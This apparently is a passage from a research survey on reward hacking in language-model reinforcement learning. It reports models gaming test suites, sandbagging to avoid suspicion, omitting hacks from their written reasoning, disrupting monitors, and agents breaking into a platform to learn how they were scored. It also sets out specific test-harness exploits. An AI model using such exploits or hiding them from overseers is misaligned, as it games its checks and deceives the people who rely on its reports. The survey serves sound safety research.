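By this definition, the answer to the table's first question is almost always yes, because any learned reward with a STARC distance above 0 from the true reward is hackable, apart from the trivial case. The definition doesn't measure how much true return a policy would lose or how likely training is to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. For instance, a dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though training would be very unlikely to find that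 policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this formally. A proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true return than the reference policy.

Suppose the reference robot decides whether to clean each room by tossing a coin. Its average true reward is 1.5, and the attic-only proxy has a correlation of 0.58 with the true reward. A robot trained on this proxy will clean the attic every day. If it does nothing else, it earns a true reward of 1, less than the coin-tossing robot earns, so the proxy is hackable. A robot trained on the attic-and-bedroom proxy earns at least 2, so that proxy isn't hackable. This answer is more useful to an overseer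 because it compares the trained policy with one the overseer already has.

### Rewards that are programs

A test suite is harder to explain as a reward than it looks. Anyone who knows the programming language can read a test, such as one that checks whether the program's answer equals 9, but the tests run on a computer that the policy's own program can affect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models on programming problems that allowed three hacks.

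- The program can return an object with its own rule for equality, which makes it equal to everything, including 9.
- The program can stop the run before the tests finish and return the code that means success.
- The program can create a configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically, and the file changes the recorded result to "passed".

In each case, the line that compares the answer with 9 is correct. The flaw is in how the test interacts with the language, operating system or testing tool. To explain this reward, an overseer has to consider everything the policy's program can change while the tests run. It also helps to submit programs that obviously don't solve the problem, such as one that exits immediately, and check that they score 0.

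An engineer can fix a flaw in a program exactly, which is rarely possible with a neural network, but somebody has to find the flaw first. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) notes that finding flaws becomes harder as training environments grow more complex and closer to real work. It also cites reports that new hacks have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them.

### From a bias in the reward to a habit in the policy

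When the reward is learned, an overseer usually looks for biases. Nadaf's library includes pairs of answers for testing for biases related to length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. *RewardExplainer* starts without such a list. It identified six possible hacks from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, after discarding explanations that failed a counterfactual test.

In the experiment with edited reward heads, removing the preference for length led to shorter answers, which supports the prediction that a policy will learn whatever its reward model favours. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) found that correcting one bias can activate another.

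They trained Llama-3.2-3B on a reward model from Skywork and subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected reward = reward − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

With λ = 4, the length penalty takes 2 points off an answer that is 50 tokens longer. The experiment used four policies trained at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the policies express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their pre-training levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

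Fein and colleagues had found that five reward models, including this one, preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant ones. An overseer who knew this could have predicted the overconfidence, but the prediction would have been wrong for the policies trained without a length penalty. A made-up example shows how that can happen.

| Kind of answer | Original score | Score after subtracting 3 from long answers |
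|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | 5 | 2 |
| Short and cautious | 3 | 3 |
| Short and confident | 4 | 4 |

The original reward already scores confident short answers above cautious short ones. This has little effect while long, cautious answers score highest, but it determines which answer scores highest once the long ones lose their advantage. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, the outcome depends on how the biased answer scores against the alternatives.

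Tests of the reward model alone can miss reward hacking. A common correction for length bias treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, estimates the weight on length from a set of test answers, and subtracts the length term. When the weights are estimated again on the same answers, the weight on length is 0 by construction and the other weights are unchanged. But training on the corrected reward then produces a policy whose answers may be unlike any in the test set, so the correction may not hold for them.

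Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, shifted the policy to a different bias or made the answers worse. This is true even if the test includes the true reward of every answer. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they reviewed reported the evidence needed to show success. The improvements that *RewardExplainer* reports on reward model benchmarks have the same limitation.

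An overseer can diagnose reward hacking by examining the answers a policy gives after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two starting policies, with either full training or best-of-n sampling, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. Best-of-n needs no training, so an overseer can use it to look for a substitute bias before starting a long training run.

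### Predicting when a hack will take over

Early research on learned rewards described the problem as over-optimisation. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, but then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

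Researchers now try to predict the turning point before training. CriticHack, the check on the drawer-opening robot, predicted from a reward model's scores which wrong outcome would become more common. Deng and colleagues instead predict the onset of a known hack, which they define as the first training step where at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

Researchers recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with planted loopholes. A policy's hacking rate before training did not determine how soon that rate reached 50%. Some policies that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach 50% than policies that hacked less. The same starting policy could also reach it at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem. The timing differed even between runs with identical settings.

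Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network's weights. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it correctly, hack it or do something else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts from these probabilities, and then updates them. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α · old probabilities + β,

where α and β depend on the attempts just drawn. The factor α strengthens or weakens what the model already does, and β adds new tendencies. A successful hack on one problem can therefore raise the probability of hacking on others.

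The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same plan gave an error of 23.5%, probably because five runs are too few to average out random variation. The simulator also ranked the plans by risk more accurately, with a correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

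Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to search for safer orderings of the same problems, and found some that let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. More attempts per problem also made hacking take over sooner. One likely reason is that training can only reinforce a hack the model has tried. If 1% of attempts are hacks, the chance that at least one appears is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64.

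An explanation of the reward could not have produced these forecasts, because the onset varied between plans that had the same loophole. But neither method replaces the search for flaws in the reward. SimHack only works for a hack that somebody has already found and can detect automatically, and it needs reference runs on the same set of problems. CriticHack needs someone to name the bad outcome in advance.

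Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) extends the question from hacks to any model trait. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### Misbehaviour that the reward never paid for

Once a policy exists, an overseer can look for hacks in its outputs, which is fairly simple when a hack leaves a trace, such as a program that redefines equality. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during capabilities-focused training, which included no safety training. These versions searched for or read the grading script in up to a third of attempts at tasks designed to reveal interest in the grader. Højmark and colleagues also describe an evaluation by METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

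Counting hacks can miss other things the policy learned at the same time. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models trained in the company's coding environments, after learning to hack them, also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, a case of emergent misalignment. Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with openly available models, because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training environments.

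The models learned about the hacks in one of two ways. In one version, the prompt included a description of the hacks and a request not to use them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention the hacks, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing them. The reward depended mostly on whether the program passed the tests and partly on whether the reasoning was in the right format.

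With the prompt, all four models learned to hack under most settings, but with the documents, only the two Olmo models did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in three of the evaluations, and their overall score.

| Model trained on documents | Overall | Alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
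| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The wider misbehaviour was real but uneven, and most of the increase came from one evaluation. Compared with a control given the same training with the hacks disabled, the increase was clear for the 32B model but less certain for the 7B model, whose control had also become slightly worse. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model became less misaligned than either its control or its starting point, even though it hacked.

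These results support a weaker claim than Anthropic's, that learning to hack can spread to other behaviour but does not always. Either way, explaining the reward would not have revealed the problem, because the reward was given for passing tests and nothing in it favoured framing a colleague.

A remedy called inoculation prompting suggests the same. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, but leave the reward for hacking unchanged. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly prevents the wider misbehaviour. So what the policy learns from a hack seems to depend on whether the hack conflicts with its instructions, as well as on how much reward the hack earns.

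### The policy's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can be the most direct evidence of a hack. Højmark and colleagues mention a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

A model's reasoning can leave out what influenced its actions. In Højmark and colleagues' tests of two o3 versions, the models reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in some attempts they targeted the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

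Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that directly trained the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

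If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from 11 to about 46. An overseer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks, although it comes from only one pair of small runs.

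Golechha and colleagues found a less obvious cause of misleading reasoning, a KL penalty. With the penalty, Olmo 32B still learned to hack but more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem properly, even though the penalty did not target mentions of hacking. This is possibly because honest-sounding reasoning is closer to what the original model would have written, so it is penalized less. The researchers saw more misalignment in the runs without the penalty, where the model discussed its hacks openly, so candid reasoning does not mean that a model is safer.

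A model's reasoning is more likely to omit a real hack than to report one that didn't happen. If a model writes that it will fool the tests and then does so, the overseer has little reason to doubt the explanation. Reasoning that never mentions a hack is much weaker evidence that there was none, especially if training in any way rewarded or penalized what the reasoning says. The overseer should therefore identify hacks from the programs themselves first, then check how many of them the reasoning mentions.

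### Whether the policy aims at the score

A policy's outputs and reasoning cannot show whether it is aiming for a high score. If the grader rewards what the user wants, a policy trying to help the user will write the same program as one trying to score well. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore test whether the model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

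The researchers train the model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe a new preference as a fact. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose the answer it thinks the evaluator wants. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used similar training to give models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models began to act accordingly.

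A belief about the grader alone is still ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. So the documents always describe two parties who want opposite things. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants feature f and the developer wants the reverse, and another copy learns the opposite. The measure is

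gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the developer wants it.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that follows the grader has a positive gap.

To validate the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party for all three models. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result also means that a small gap can mislead.

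They then applied the method to o3 at different stages of training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the job only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
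|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an overseer who saw only that behaviour might have called it honest.

The researchers also measured three harmless features of programming style on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed little otherwise. Better absorption of documents alone therefore cannot explain the increase. The increase was clear in some sets of tasks but uncertain in others, and the result may not apply to ordinary conversation. The models also did not always recall the documents while working, so a small gap does not prove that a model is indifferent to its grader.

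Turner argues that reward strengthens behaviour without necessarily becoming the policy's aim. On this view, a policy could hack out of habit, but the late o3 version did more than that, because its behaviour changed with what it believed the grader would reward. Hacking and aiming at the score also seem to be related. A version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to hack had an average gap of 86 points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original model. Training Kimi K2.5 to hack raised its gap only from 2 points to 15.

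A model's internal activity can provide further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5's internal patterns differed between environments that were easier and harder to hack. Pushing the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This result is stronger evidence than detecting the pattern alone, because a model could represent the grader without acting on it.

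Interest in the grader can also have serious consequences outside training. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly wanted to understand how their evaluation was scored. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents worked for days to make the scorer accept cheats.

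Newer models may hack less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is an improvement in behavior, but it doesn't reveal why the models cheat less, because a model that aims at its score will also stop cheating once it expects the grader to notice.

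How to repair a policy depends on why it hacks. If it has learned one trick, fixing the tests and training further removes the reward for that trick. Højmark and colleagues warn that if the policy aims at the score, the same training may only update its beliefs about what the grader checks. After a repair, an overseer should therefore repeat the test with new documents as well as count the remaining hacks.
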